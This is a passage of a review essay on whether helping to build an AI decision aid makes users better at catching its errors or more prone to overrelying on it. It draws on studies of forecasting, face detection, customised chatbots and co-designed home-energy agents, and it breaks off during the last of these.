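# How User Involvement in Development Shapes Later Overreliance on AI Decision Aids

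## What overreliance is and how users take part in building a decision aid

A decision aid is a system that advises a person who still makes the decision. Examples include a program that proposes a diagnosis to a doctor, a sales forecast on a planner's screen, and a chat assistant that recommends one of two contracts. Overreliance means accepting such advice when it is wrong. The problem first drew attention in aviation and healthcare, which automated early. It is now also a legal question because the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of AI in high-stakes uses, and that oversight works only if the person in charge can tell bad recommendations from good ones.

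Many people who use a decision aid also helped make it. Nurses advise on the design of a hospital alert, analysts pick the variables that go into a forecast, and office workers write standing instructions for their own assistants. That experience might make them better at catching the aid's errors, or just more willing to follow its advice. Few studies have tested this directly. Most measured something related, such as how much people said they trusted an aid or whether they chose to use it, so the terms need to be used carefully.

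### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Most later work takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation*, which describes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. A doctor who expects a diagnostic program to help her with most patients trusts it, whether or not she follows its advice. Reliance is behaviour, and she relies on the program when she enters its diagnosis in the chart.

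People's trust in a system may not match their reliance on it. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe the reverse, a person who has a low opinion of a system but has to depend on it. Questionnaire results can even suggest the opposite of how people behave. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high for complacent attitudes to automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

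Still, trust usually helps predict what a person will do. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave 20 doctors 30 diagnostic problems and a simulated aid. For each problem, the doctors answered alone, saw the aid's answer, gave a final answer, learned the correct diagnosis and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the aid's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The study did not assign levels of trust, so this is a correlation, and the doctors had no part in making the aid. But acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice rose together, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve decisions by raising trust.

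Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, as when a doctor signs off on a mistaken diagnosis, and its rate is the share of wrong advice that a user accepts. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the doctor overrules a correct diagnosis, and its rate is the share of correct advice that a user rejects.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the aid is, both overall and from case to case. A radiologist has it if she relies on an aid for adult chest scans, where it does well, and double-checks it on children's scans, where it does badly. Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between the level of trust and the aid's capability. They use "resolution" for how precisely trust changes with differences in capability, and "specificity" for how far trust attaches to one function or moment rather than to the whole system. A user can have about the right amount of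 trust on average and still trust the aid equally in cases where its reliability differs widely.

Automation bias is the habit of letting an automated cue replace one's own search for information. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, quote the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared. In an error of commission, the user follows a wrong recommendation, as when a recruiter leaves in place a score that clearly does not fit the application. An overreliance rate includes errors of omission only if the experimenter treats the absence of an alert as advice that nothing is wrong, and in many experiments the aid always gives explicit advice.

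Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. In another of Lee and See's cases, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Complacency tends to appear when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

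Algorithm aversion, by contrast, means refusing to use an algorithm that performs better than the person does, often after seeing it err. For example, a sales planner might drop a forecasting model after one bad month even though her own forecasts are less accurate. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) attributes the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. Underreliance is broader because it also includes rejecting correct advice out of haste or a misreading, without any dislike of algorithms.

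### Four outcomes, and two ways to count them

Advice is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Good decision | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Error caught |

The table leaves out what the user would have decided alone. If a doctor reaches a wrong diagnosis, then sees the aid propose the same one and keeps it, the table counts this as overreliance, even though the aid may not have changed the decision. Many experimenters therefore now ask users for an answer before showing them the advice. The field has no agreed measure of reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten scored reliance over all cases, as the table does, and ten scored only cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice. The remaining two sorted every combination of first answer, advice and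 final answer.

The choice of measure matters. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person and was right, people took its advice in only 34% of cases, an underreliance rate of 66%. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases, an overreliance rate of 20%. By this measure, people seem more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

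Across all cases, the AI was wrong in about 23 out of 100, and in 13 of those the person had disagreed with it beforehand. In the other ten, the person had already given the same wrong answer. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, as Berger and colleagues also assume, those ten count as accepted errors too. Overreliance is then roughly 55% and underreliance roughly 18%, so counting all cases makes the same people look credulous. Overreliance rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies counted the same way.

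### Telling right advice from wrong, and being willing to accept it

A user can lower the overreliance rate by rejecting more advice of every kind, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates these two kinds of change. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who oversee AI systems in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Berger and colleagues used their approach to study advice.

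Let H be the share of right advice the user accepts, which is one minus the underreliance rate. Let F be the share of wrong advice the user accepts, which is the overreliance rate. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, larger shares give positive values, and smaller shares give negative ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′ ("d prime"), measures discrimination, or how well the user tells right advice from wrong. It is zero when someone accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it grows as the difference between the two acceptance rates increases. The second number, the criterion c, measures general willingness to accept advice. It is negative for a user who tends to accept advice regardless of its quality and positive for one who tends to reject it. When users disagreed with the advice, the average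 acceptance rates from Berger and colleagues were 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice. These give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means that users could barely tell right opposing advice from wrong and were reluctant to accept either.

The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) scores people on catching errors in AI-assisted work, so a hit is a caught error and the meaning of c's sign is reversed. The paper also addresses the problem that tests often contain only a handful of errors. A user who accepts none of five wrong answers has F = 0, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add one half to the count and one to the total, which makes F 0.5/6, or about 0.08. With so few errors, d′ is a rough estimate for any one person, so it is better to combine several tests.

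### A worked example

A hypothetical aid gives 100 yes-or-no answers, 20 of which are wrong. Because each question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer always ends up with the right one. At first the user accepts 60 of the 80 right answers (H = 0.75) and 8 of the 20 wrong ones (F = 0.40). The z-scores of H and F are 0.674 and −0.253, and the difference between them, d′, is about 0.93. The user makes 72 correct decisions by accepting 60 right answers and rejecting 12 wrong ones.

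The user then takes part in developing the aid and afterwards works through 100 new answers, again with 20 wrong. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before taking part | 60 | 8 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 72 |
| After, if the user becomes more accepting | 72 | 14 | 0.76 | −0.90 | 78 |
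| After, if the user becomes more discerning | 72 | 4 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 88 |

The more discerning user has learned to tell good advice from bad more reliably, with discrimination more than doubling and the criterion (c) hardly moving. The more accepting user has, if anything, lost a little discrimination, and nearly all the change is in c. This user's correct decisions still rise from 72 to 78, while the overreliance rate rises from 40% to 70%. Both rise because the aid's right answers outnumber its wrong ones four to one, so accepting more good advice adds 12 correct decisions and accepting more bad advice removes only 6.

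People with different theories about participation could each cite the more accepting user as evidence. Those who think taking part is educational can point to the better accuracy, those who think it breeds undue trust can point to the 70% figure, and those who think the problem was unused advice can point to the fall in underreliance from 25% to 10%. A study that reports only one of these figures cannot settle which theory is right.

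Whether the more accepting user is better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one, the change has made matters worse, even with six more correct decisions. A person who accepted all 100 answers unread would be correct 80 times, so the more accepting user, at 78, still does worse than the aid alone, and only the more discerning user does better.

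### What counts as taking part

Participation covers any part a future user takes in making an aid. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, place projects on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the project. They analysed 80 papers that called their approach participatory and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Most projects asked people for input on particular settings and left the key design decisions to the developers, so a study's report that users "participated" is weak evidence that they shaped the aid.

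*Consultation* is the lightest form. Users describe their needs or comment on a proposal, and the designers decide. For example, ward nurses might tell a vendor which alerts they find useless. In *co-design*, users and designers develop the aid together, as when nurses and engineers jointly draft the alert rules. Delgado and colleagues stress that co-design runs through the whole design process. They also report that critics use the term "pseudo-participation" for exercises in which people only choose among options that somebody else prepared.

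*Process control* means having a say in how the aid is built, including its inputs or algorithm. A planner who picks the forecasting model has process control. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that such choices can leave users more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts afterwards. Fewer adjustments mean more reliance, but the finding does not show whether the forecasts users left alone were good. The paper also notes that people do not always pick the best model, though they are often good at avoiding the worst.

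*Labelling or correcting outputs* turns the user's judgment into training data. A radiologist who outlines tumours on scans does this, as does a clerk whose corrections go back to the developer. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) mentions a project in which a participant trained a model of their own values and preferences, which is about as direct an influence as labelling can give. By contrast, someone who labels a few hundred images among millions may never learn whether the labels changed anything.

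*Outcome control* is the power to change the aid's output before it is used. In an experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 73.9% of participants who could adjust a model's predictions chose to rely on it, against 51.1% of those who could not. This measured willingness to use the aid, not how many wrong predictions people went on to accept. Both groups also used the same model and had no part in building it, so outcome control is a marginal form of participation. Users who can edit an output may still miss what is wrong with it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach let 260 people edit the scores that a supposed hiring algorithm gave to applicants. Those who received ethnically biased scores made more changes than the others, yet when the researchers asked, about 60% of them had not noticed the bias.

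*Configuring one's own assistant* is now the most common form of user involvement. A user writes standing instructions, supplies documents or sets the tone of the answers. These choices can substantially change the advice, usually without changing the underlying model. The user who configures the assistant is nearly always the one who then relies on it.

In *testing before release*, future users try the aid and report what goes wrong. The organisers may add seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong outputs mixed in with real ones, to see whether a reviewer catches them. Testers may change little in the aid but still see more of its failures than anyone on the design panel.

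These forms of involvement probably affect reliance differently, because they teach people different things. Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works), and its purpose (why its designers made it). Consultation mostly informs users about purpose, so a nurse who was consulted can know why the hospital wanted an alert without knowing when it fails. Choosing inputs or algorithms mostly informs users about process. Testing and correcting the aid shows them how it performs, including when it fails.

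### What "later" reliance requires

To show that participation affects later reliance, a study has to observe people using the aid on new cases after their participation has ended. The cases have to be new because a radiologist who labelled a scan last month may remember the answer, and could reject the aid's error on it without any general sense of where the aid goes wrong. Participation has to be over because a user who is still changing the aid, or editing its output, is partly judging their own work. This second condition is hard to meet for personal assistants, whose users may never stop adjusting them, but a researcher can at least freeze the settings during the test.

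The study also needs a comparison group that uses the same finished aid but had no part in developing it. Participation can improve the aid, and better advice raises the number of correct decisions even if the user has not changed. Participation can also change which errors remain, because users who correct an aid remove the mistakes they can see and may leave the ones they are worst at seeing. Comparing participants with users of an older version would mix these changes in the aid with any change in the users.

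Researchers and designers have three different expectations about how helping to build a decision aid affects users' later reliance on it. The first is that users learn where the aid fails, so they reject more of its wrong advice and keep accepting its right advice. The second is that users come to trust the aid more than is warranted, so they accept more of its errors. The third is that people who would otherwise reject good advice become willing to use it when they have a say in the aid's design.

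## The view that taking part teaches users when to distrust the aid

On the most optimistic view, people who help develop a decision aid learn its weaknesses. They have seen it make mistakes and know what data it uses, so they later hesitate to rely on it when it is likely to be wrong.

The idea comes from participatory design, which holds that people should help design the systems they will work with. Its advocates claim many benefits, mostly concerning the system or the organisation. *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development* (2009) lists five that Damodaran described in 1996. Four are that users supply more accurate requirements, save developers from building costly features nobody wants, accept the system more readily and gain a larger part in their organisation's decisions. The fifth, and the relevant one here, is that users understand the system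 better and so use it more effectively.

### Why understanding should improve reliance

In an influential argument from aviation, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) starts from the pilot's responsibility for the flight. To command an aircraft, pilots must be involved in flying it, and to be involved they need information. They also have to monitor the automation, because it sometimes fails in ways that nobody predicted. They do this by comparing its behaviour with an internal model of how it normally behaves, so a pilot without such a model cannot tell when it is behaving abnormally.

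Billings used "involved" to mean involved in the flight, though he hoped his report would get designers and pilots talking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further in *Automation* (2003) and advised designers to involve users in design, citing a later work by Billings among its sources. Its reason was that users know what information they need. The FAA also held that users need an accurate mental model to monitor automation well, but for that it suggested training. Advocates of participation still have to show that helping to design an aid gives people that model.

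Lee and See give the best account of how taking part might teach users when to distrust an aid. They describe three bases for trust: performance, process and purpose. People reason from one basis to another, so someone who knows how a program computes a forecast can work out where it will do badly before it does. Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be fragile. An ordinary user mostly sees performance, while someone who sat through the design meetings may know about all three.

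Lee and See's advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and they cite some evidence that knowing an aid's limits helps. Air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after training on how the aids' reliability varied with the situation. Pilots who knew that a predictor was imperfect divided their attention better between its output and the raw data. Both groups gained this knowledge without helping to build the aids.

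### From building an aid to knowing where it fails

Sales forecasting shows how the learning would work, because it is fairly clear when a person should overrule the aid. A statistical model picks up trends and seasons well, but it has too little data to predict the effect of an unusual promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence (2003), in *The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness*, therefore argue that planners should leave the forecast alone in ordinary weeks and adjust it for events the model cannot know about. But planners often adjust forecasts when they have no extra information, which makes the forecasts worse, and during promotions they tend to ignore the model altogether, even when it has the underlying pattern right.

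Suppose a planner joins the team that is building such a model. She compares its trial forecasts with actual sales and sees that the misses cluster in promotion weeks. Then she learns why: the model's data contain no promotion calendar. She now expects misses from other events the data leave out, such as a competitor's price cut. She persuades the team to add the calendar. By the end she knows that she can leave the forecasts for ordinary weeks unchanged, that those for promotion weeks have improved, and that she still has to adjust for competitors' prices herself.

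A user who helps develop an aid can learn from its errors only if someone shows her the true outcomes and the errors resemble those she will meet later. According to Fildes and colleagues, showing forecasters only the latest result can harm their forecasts, because they read too much into noise. Information about the structure of the task, such as which variables are correlated with sales, helps more. The user's own contribution also makes part of her knowledge out of date. Once the promotion calendar is in the model, she has to stop distrusting the model in promotion weeks.

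Still, time spent with a system does seem to help. Fildes and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which users who spent a larger share of their time practising on a forecasting system before the real task tended to forecast more accurately. This was a correlation, and practising with a system differs considerably from designing it.

### An experiment with a simulated face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested part of this mechanism. They recruited 157 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and dropped four who too often misjudged whether an output was correct, leaving 153. Each participant reviewed 90 images, in three rounds of 30, with boxes supposedly drawn by an AI system around the human faces it found. The researchers had actually prepared the boxes by hand and made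 18 of the 90 images wrong, either by leaving a face unmarked or by putting a box around another object.

The experiment crossed two ways of taking part with three patterns of accuracy. One group corrected the system's outputs by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for the pretend update, but the corrections never changed the system. The other group only marked each output as correct or incorrect, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end. In each group, some people saw accuracy rise from 70% to 80% to 90%, some saw it stay at 80%, and some saw it fall from 90% to 80% to 70%. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

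Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each round. At the end, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was reliable, that its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. The researchers combined these three ratings into a measure of trust.

Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections and less if it did not, because earlier research on human teams had found that people's trust depends on whether others heed their input. But people who corrected outputs trusted the system less than people who did not (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01), a difference that accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust scores. They also thought it was less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01). Neither effect depended on whether the system got better, got worse or stayed the same.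 Among those who made corrections, people who saw the system improve agreed more strongly that it was using their input properly than people who saw no change, but apparently this did not restore their trust.

The researchers' explanation is that correcting an error takes more time and effort than agreeing with a right answer, so people remembered the errors. They add that people may simply have found the corrections a nuisance.

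### Better calibration or a general loss of trust?

Advocates of the learning view often hope for this kind of result, since people who worked on the errors became more sceptical. It is less clear whether their estimates of the system's accuracy also improved. The system was right on 80% of images overall, so a lower estimate is better only if the people who made no corrections were overestimating. The statistical tests establish that the two groups differed, but not which was closer to the true figure.

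Honeycutt and colleagues also asked participants how much they thought the system had changed over the three rounds. Participants noticed when it got better or worse, but the answers of those who had corrected its outputs did not differ detectably from the others'. If making corrections had taught people to follow the system's performance more closely, their answers would probably have differed.

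The experiment could not show much about catching errors either. The researchers did not compare how well the two groups spotted mistakes, and they chose faces so that anyone could tell whether an output was right. A radiologist using an aid for chest scans cannot always tell. Participants also never had to decide whether to follow the system on new cases after their corrections had ended. The researchers varied when the errors came but not which kinds of image the system got wrong, so participants could learn little beyond its overall error rate.

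Honeycutt and colleagues themselves treat the lost trust as a bias that designers should try to avoid. They worry that users who distrust a good system will fall back on their own, worse judgement.

The hypothetical user in the earlier worked example accepted 75% of the aid's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Suppose that correcting outputs makes this user warier of all its answers, right or wrong, so that z(H) and z(F) both fall by 0.5. Discrimination stays at 0.93, but the user now accepts about 57% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones. A study that counted only accepted errors would show an improvement, because the overreliance rate has nearly halved, even though the user now gets only 61 of 100 decisions right, down from 72.

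Data from real users support the same conclusion. Across the task settings Srinivasan and Thomason studied, trust generally correlated more strongly with underreliance (−0.90 to −0.74) than with overreliance (0.50 to 0.78).

People can also become more or less willing to follow an aid without getting better or worse at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the way AI advice was presented changed how often people followed it but not how well they made this distinction. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Across all presentations, people overrode about 28% of its right advice and 39% of its wrong advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. They had no part in making the aid, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of participation, but it does measure the ability that participation should improve if the learning view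 is correct.

### How much influence users had

Honeycutt's participants believed they were shaping the system but had no influence on it. Advocates can fairly object that real participation would teach more. The best support for taking influence seriously comes from Lynch and Gregor (2004). In *User participation in decision support systems development*, they examined how 38 decision support systems for Australian agriculture were developed. They found that the degree of users' influence on the design was important in the relationship between participation and a system's outcome, and that influence depended on the type and depth of participation. They point out that much of the earlier research had examined whether users took part without looking closely at how they affected the design.

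Saleem (1996), in *An Empirical Test of the Contingency Approach to User Participation*, had already made a similar complaint about the field's measures. A survey that averages together users who were lightly consulted and users who had real control could easily hide an effect.

However, Lynch and Gregor studied the outcomes of systems and did not test whether individual farmers rejected bad advice. Users who influence the design may simply get a better aid. An older study of managers, *Participative Design of Strategic Decision Support Systems*, found that participation had some effect on attitudes but no measurable effect on how much managers used the system. How they used it later was related to what they had contributed during design, which is compatible with the idea that people learn about the parts they worked on.

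### What the literature counts as success

Much of the case for participation rests on outcomes other than whether users catch errors. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1992 meta-analysis that found user involvement to be the most influential factor in the success of decision support systems, measured in various ways. *User Involvement in Information Systems*, a critical review, found weaker support for involving users than the advice to do so would suggest, and judged the empirical studies to be few, fragmented and generally flawed in method.

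Research on health care still has this problem. Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies published between 2020 and 2024 in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*. By their count, 19 assessed trust through semistructured interviews, and most of the others used rating scales. In one study of a system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, doctors and nurses said several things affected their trust, including understanding how the system was developed and being able to customise it. Tun and colleagues recommend involving stakeholders in design to foster trust.

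That may be good advice for a hospital whose staff ignore a useful tool, but interviews and rating scales cannot measure how many wrong recommendations the staff would catch. Hospital studies would need to count those errors to show whether clinicians catch more of them in tools they helped to design.

Forecasting experiments come closer to testing this view because they measure accuracy. In *The Effect of User-Developed DDS Applications of Forecasting Decision-Making Performance*, Kasper (1985) found that business game players who built their own decision support models predicted their firm's results significantly better than a comparison group. This is evidence that building a model can improve decisions, but it does not show whether the builders learned when to doubt their models or learned more about the game by modelling it.

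Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), in *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, compared two versions of a forecasting system. One let users change the look of the screen, try out several models and pick one. The other chose the best model automatically and told users the advantage of this. Users of both versions could accept the resulting forecast or change it. Users of the first version were much more satisfied with their forecasts, but they picked a poor model in about half the cases, and their final forecasts were slightly less accurate overall.

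The rest of the data offers some support for the learning view. When users with control chose a model close to the best one, they were far more accurate than users of the automatic version. Perhaps exploring the models had taught them when to adjust a forecast. But people who choose good models may be better forecasters to begin with, and the experiment did not control which users chose well.

Advocates can reasonably reply that adoption and satisfaction matter because an unused aid helps nobody, and that studies that measured only these outcomes leave the claim about learning untested. They can also say that the experiments gave people too little influence or time to learn much. The FAA's standard warns that users with high trust may overlook errors, which shows that the tradition need not confuse more trust with better use.

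The reply about influence is harder to defend for forecasting, where users did choose the model. Fildes and colleagues describe another experiment, from 2000, that bears more directly on accepting bad advice. Users were less inclined to adjust forecasts they had helped produce. Many of those forecasts were poor, often because users had kept unsuitable default settings, yet users accepted them more readily than better forecasts the system had produced without them.

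## The view that taking part makes users trust the aid too much

The forecasters who readily accepted poor forecasts they had helped produce fit the more pessimistic view that taking part makes users trust an aid too much. Supporters of this view offer several explanations, including fondness for one's own work and careless testing.

Most of the evidence for this view concerns feelings, such as how much people value something they built or how much they say they trust it. The main exception is an experiment on identifying birds, which measured how much wrong advice people accepted.

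### Valuing what one has made

The IKEA effect is the tendency to value something more because one helped to make it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, named it after the furniture company whose customers assemble their purchases at home. In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected an identical ready-made one, then bid for the box. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much had to buy, which gave students a reason to bid what the box was worth to them. Students who assembled the box bid $0.78 on average, and those who inspected it bid $0.48.

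The builders could not customise the box, so they were not paying for a better fit to their tastes. Sentiment may not fully explain the difference either. When Norton and colleagues had people fold origami frogs and cranes, the folders bid about $0.23 for their own work, while other people offered $0.05 for the same pieces. Another 14 students who folded cranes expected the average student at their university to bid about as much as they had. They seem to have overestimated how good their cranes looked to others. A planner who made the same mistake about a forecasting model would overestimate its accuracy, which is more worrying than being fond of it.

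The effect seems to depend on finishing the work. Students who built a small Lego set and then took it apart did not bid significantly more for it than for their partner's set. In another experiment, students who stopped two steps before finishing a storage box bid $0.59 for it, while those who finished bid $1.46. If decision aids work the same way, people should become more attached to a tool that their organisation puts into use than to a pilot that it abandons.

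One explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is "mine", whoever legally owns it. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) reproduced the higher willingness to pay and pointed to this feeling as a mechanism behind it. Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, found that assembling a robot increased people's empathy for it. They also describe research by Sun and Sundar in which people who set up a robot themselves rated it more favourably, partly because they felt ownership and accomplishment, although the inconvenience of setting it up lowered their ratings. Several respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) felt that they had adapted an assistant to themselves so thoroughly that it had become "their AI".

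Feeling ownership of an aid could make people slow to blame it for its mistakes. A nurse who drafted a hospital's alert rules might blame a missed alert on an unusual patient, while a colleague who hadn't worked on the rules would suspect they were at fault.

An older explanation is effort justification, which Norton and colleagues trace to Leon Festinger's work in the 1950s. People who have worked hard for something come to value it more, since otherwise they would have to admit that the work was wasted. In an experiment by Aronson and Mills, women went through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before joining a discussion group, and those who had the severe initiation liked the group most.

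These explanations lead to different predictions about decision aids. If people are justifying their effort, a year on a design committee should produce more undue trust than an afternoon adjusting settings, but if ownership matters more, the afternoon might be enough. The evidence does not settle the matter. Tsumura and Yamada report a study of five- and six-year-olds by Marsh and colleagues. The IKEA effect in that study did not depend on the children's effort, but feelings of ownership alone did not explain it either.

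Effort is also hard to separate from good reasons for trust. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021) asked 35 people to label road images for four AI agents that would supposedly assist a self-driving car. For one agent, participants only picked out the images that contained a given item, such as a stop sign. For the most demanding one, they drew a box around each object they considered relevant and named it. At the end, they chose the agent they would trust most in a car, with a ready-trained agent as a fifth option. The agent that had required the most demanding labelling received 51% of the votes, compared with 20% under an even split. Participants also felt more comfortable with this agent than with one for which they had listed the relevant objects without drawing boxes, and thought it more capable.

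The participants formed these opinions without working with any of the agents. Still, their preference was not obviously unreasonable, because precise labels tend to produce better models. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the participants understood this. The study relied on questionnaires, so it can't show whether people would have accepted more mistakes from the agent they favoured.

### Attachment that leaves trust or decisions unchanged

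*MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022) compared how people valued and traded financial portfolios they had built themselves with how they treated portfolios they had not built. The design excluded the effects of customization, real ownership and learning. Building a portfolio made people feel more attached to it, but they did not value it more highly or trade it differently. This is a problem for arguments that infer overreliance directly from the IKEA effect, because trading is much closer to following advice than bidding for a storage box is.

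Customization does not reliably raise trust either. In *Make your own*, Wald, Heyselaar and Bosse (2021) had 171 people chat with a chatbot for ten minutes about their interests. Before the chat, 81 people chose its gender, skin tone, eye and hair colour, nationality, favourite subject and name, while the other 90 got a standard version. A researcher edited the chatbot's messages by hand to match the participants' choices. On a seven-point scale, those who customized the chatbot gave it an average trust score of 3.68, and the rest gave it 3.32. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.163).

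Customization made the chatbot seem more human, and people who found it more human trusted it more. Wald and colleagues estimated that customization raised trust indirectly in this way (effect 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.58). However, they did not control how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so the link between humanness and trust is a correlation. They had also planned for 249 participants and may have missed a small direct effect.

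Choosing a chatbot's hair colour does not let a user influence the quality of its advice, and the participants received no advice to accept or reject. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that any kind of customization creates trust, but it provides little evidence about users who choose an aid's inputs or correct its answers.

Users' belief that they influenced an aid may affect their trust more than any actual influence. Wald and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Xiao and colleagues falsely told participants that their stated preferences would help the system find the best chatbot for them. Those participants rated the chatbot as more likeable, trustworthy and useful. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), by contrast, the assistant did the personalizing itself, and neither tailoring its answers to the user's context nor making them warmer changed trust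 significantly. Outside the laboratory, some people who customize chatbots call them more trustworthy, though *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) cautions that their trust may not reflect any improvement in performance.

### Testing that stops once the output looks right

The way users test an aid can also make them overconfident. A purchasing manager setting up an assistant to recommend suppliers might try it on one order, dislike the recommendation, and keep rewriting her instructions and retrying until the recommendation looks right. Because she stops there, her last test is sure to be a success, no matter how often the assistant would fail on other orders.

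Trying a few new orders would help less than she might expect. If the assistant is wrong on 20% of orders, it still has about an even chance of getting three in a row right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). She may also be unable to tell a good recommendation from one that only sounds good, and then more tests would only make her more confident.

People do seem to test in this way. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* on the researcher Qian Yang describes a study in which ten people, from professional programmers to beginners, designed instructions for a language model. They tried ideas as they occurred to them but struggled to make systematic progress. The same habit appears in vibe coding, where people have an AI model write software from their description, often without reading the code. According to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' own accounts, some users took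 a successful run as proof that a program was correct, and others did no checking.

Experience makes a difference, though. The programmers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) planned new features themselves or revised the AI's plans, and they reviewed its code closely. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) also found automated tests in 42.9% of vibe-coded projects from 2025 and 57.4% of those from 2026, rising to 72.2% late in the year. But the study did not assess how good the tests were, and coding agents now often write tests without being asked, so the increase does not show that users themselves are checking more.

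If early stopping is the main cause of undue trust, an organisation can correct it fairly simply by giving the people who configure an aid a larger set of test cases with known answers, including some that the aid gets wrong. Attachment would be harder to correct, since people who are fond of an aid can excuse the failures they see.

### Recognising oneself in the aid's answers

Two further mechanisms apply mainly to aids that speak for their users or advise them on personal matters. The first is the Barnum effect, the tendency to take a general statement as a personal one, as when someone finds a psychic's vague reading accurate. An assistant might tell a user that she cares about the environment but wants to stay in control of her own home. That describes many people, but if she has spent an hour telling the assistant about herself, she has good reason to think the answer is about her in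 particular.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others or to oneself. A user may endorse an aid's answer because it is kinder or more thoughtful than her own would have been. She may also be polite about an aid when the person asking for her opinion helped her build it. Neither has much bearing on whether a radiologist accepts an aid's mistaken report of a tumour, because the report isn't about the radiologist.

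### Twelve people and their energy agents

Fell (2026) argues in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* that several of these mechanisms can work together. Fell helped 12 people in the UK design AI agents that would state their preferences about home energy, such as whether they would accept limits on their electricity use for a lower bill. Such an agent could later recommend or choose an electricity tariff for a household.

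Participants first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and circumstances. GPT-5, a large language model, turned each person's answers into a written description. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and added information they thought the agent should have. One wanted the description to include that she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows. Participants then answered three energy scenarios and saw the agent's answers to them. When the answers differed substantially, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description and ran the scenario again. Participants therefore had real influence over their own agents, although Fell chose the scenarios and the procedure.

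Afterwards, the participants completed a survey with five new scenarios, and Fell had the agents answer the same scenarios separately. Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

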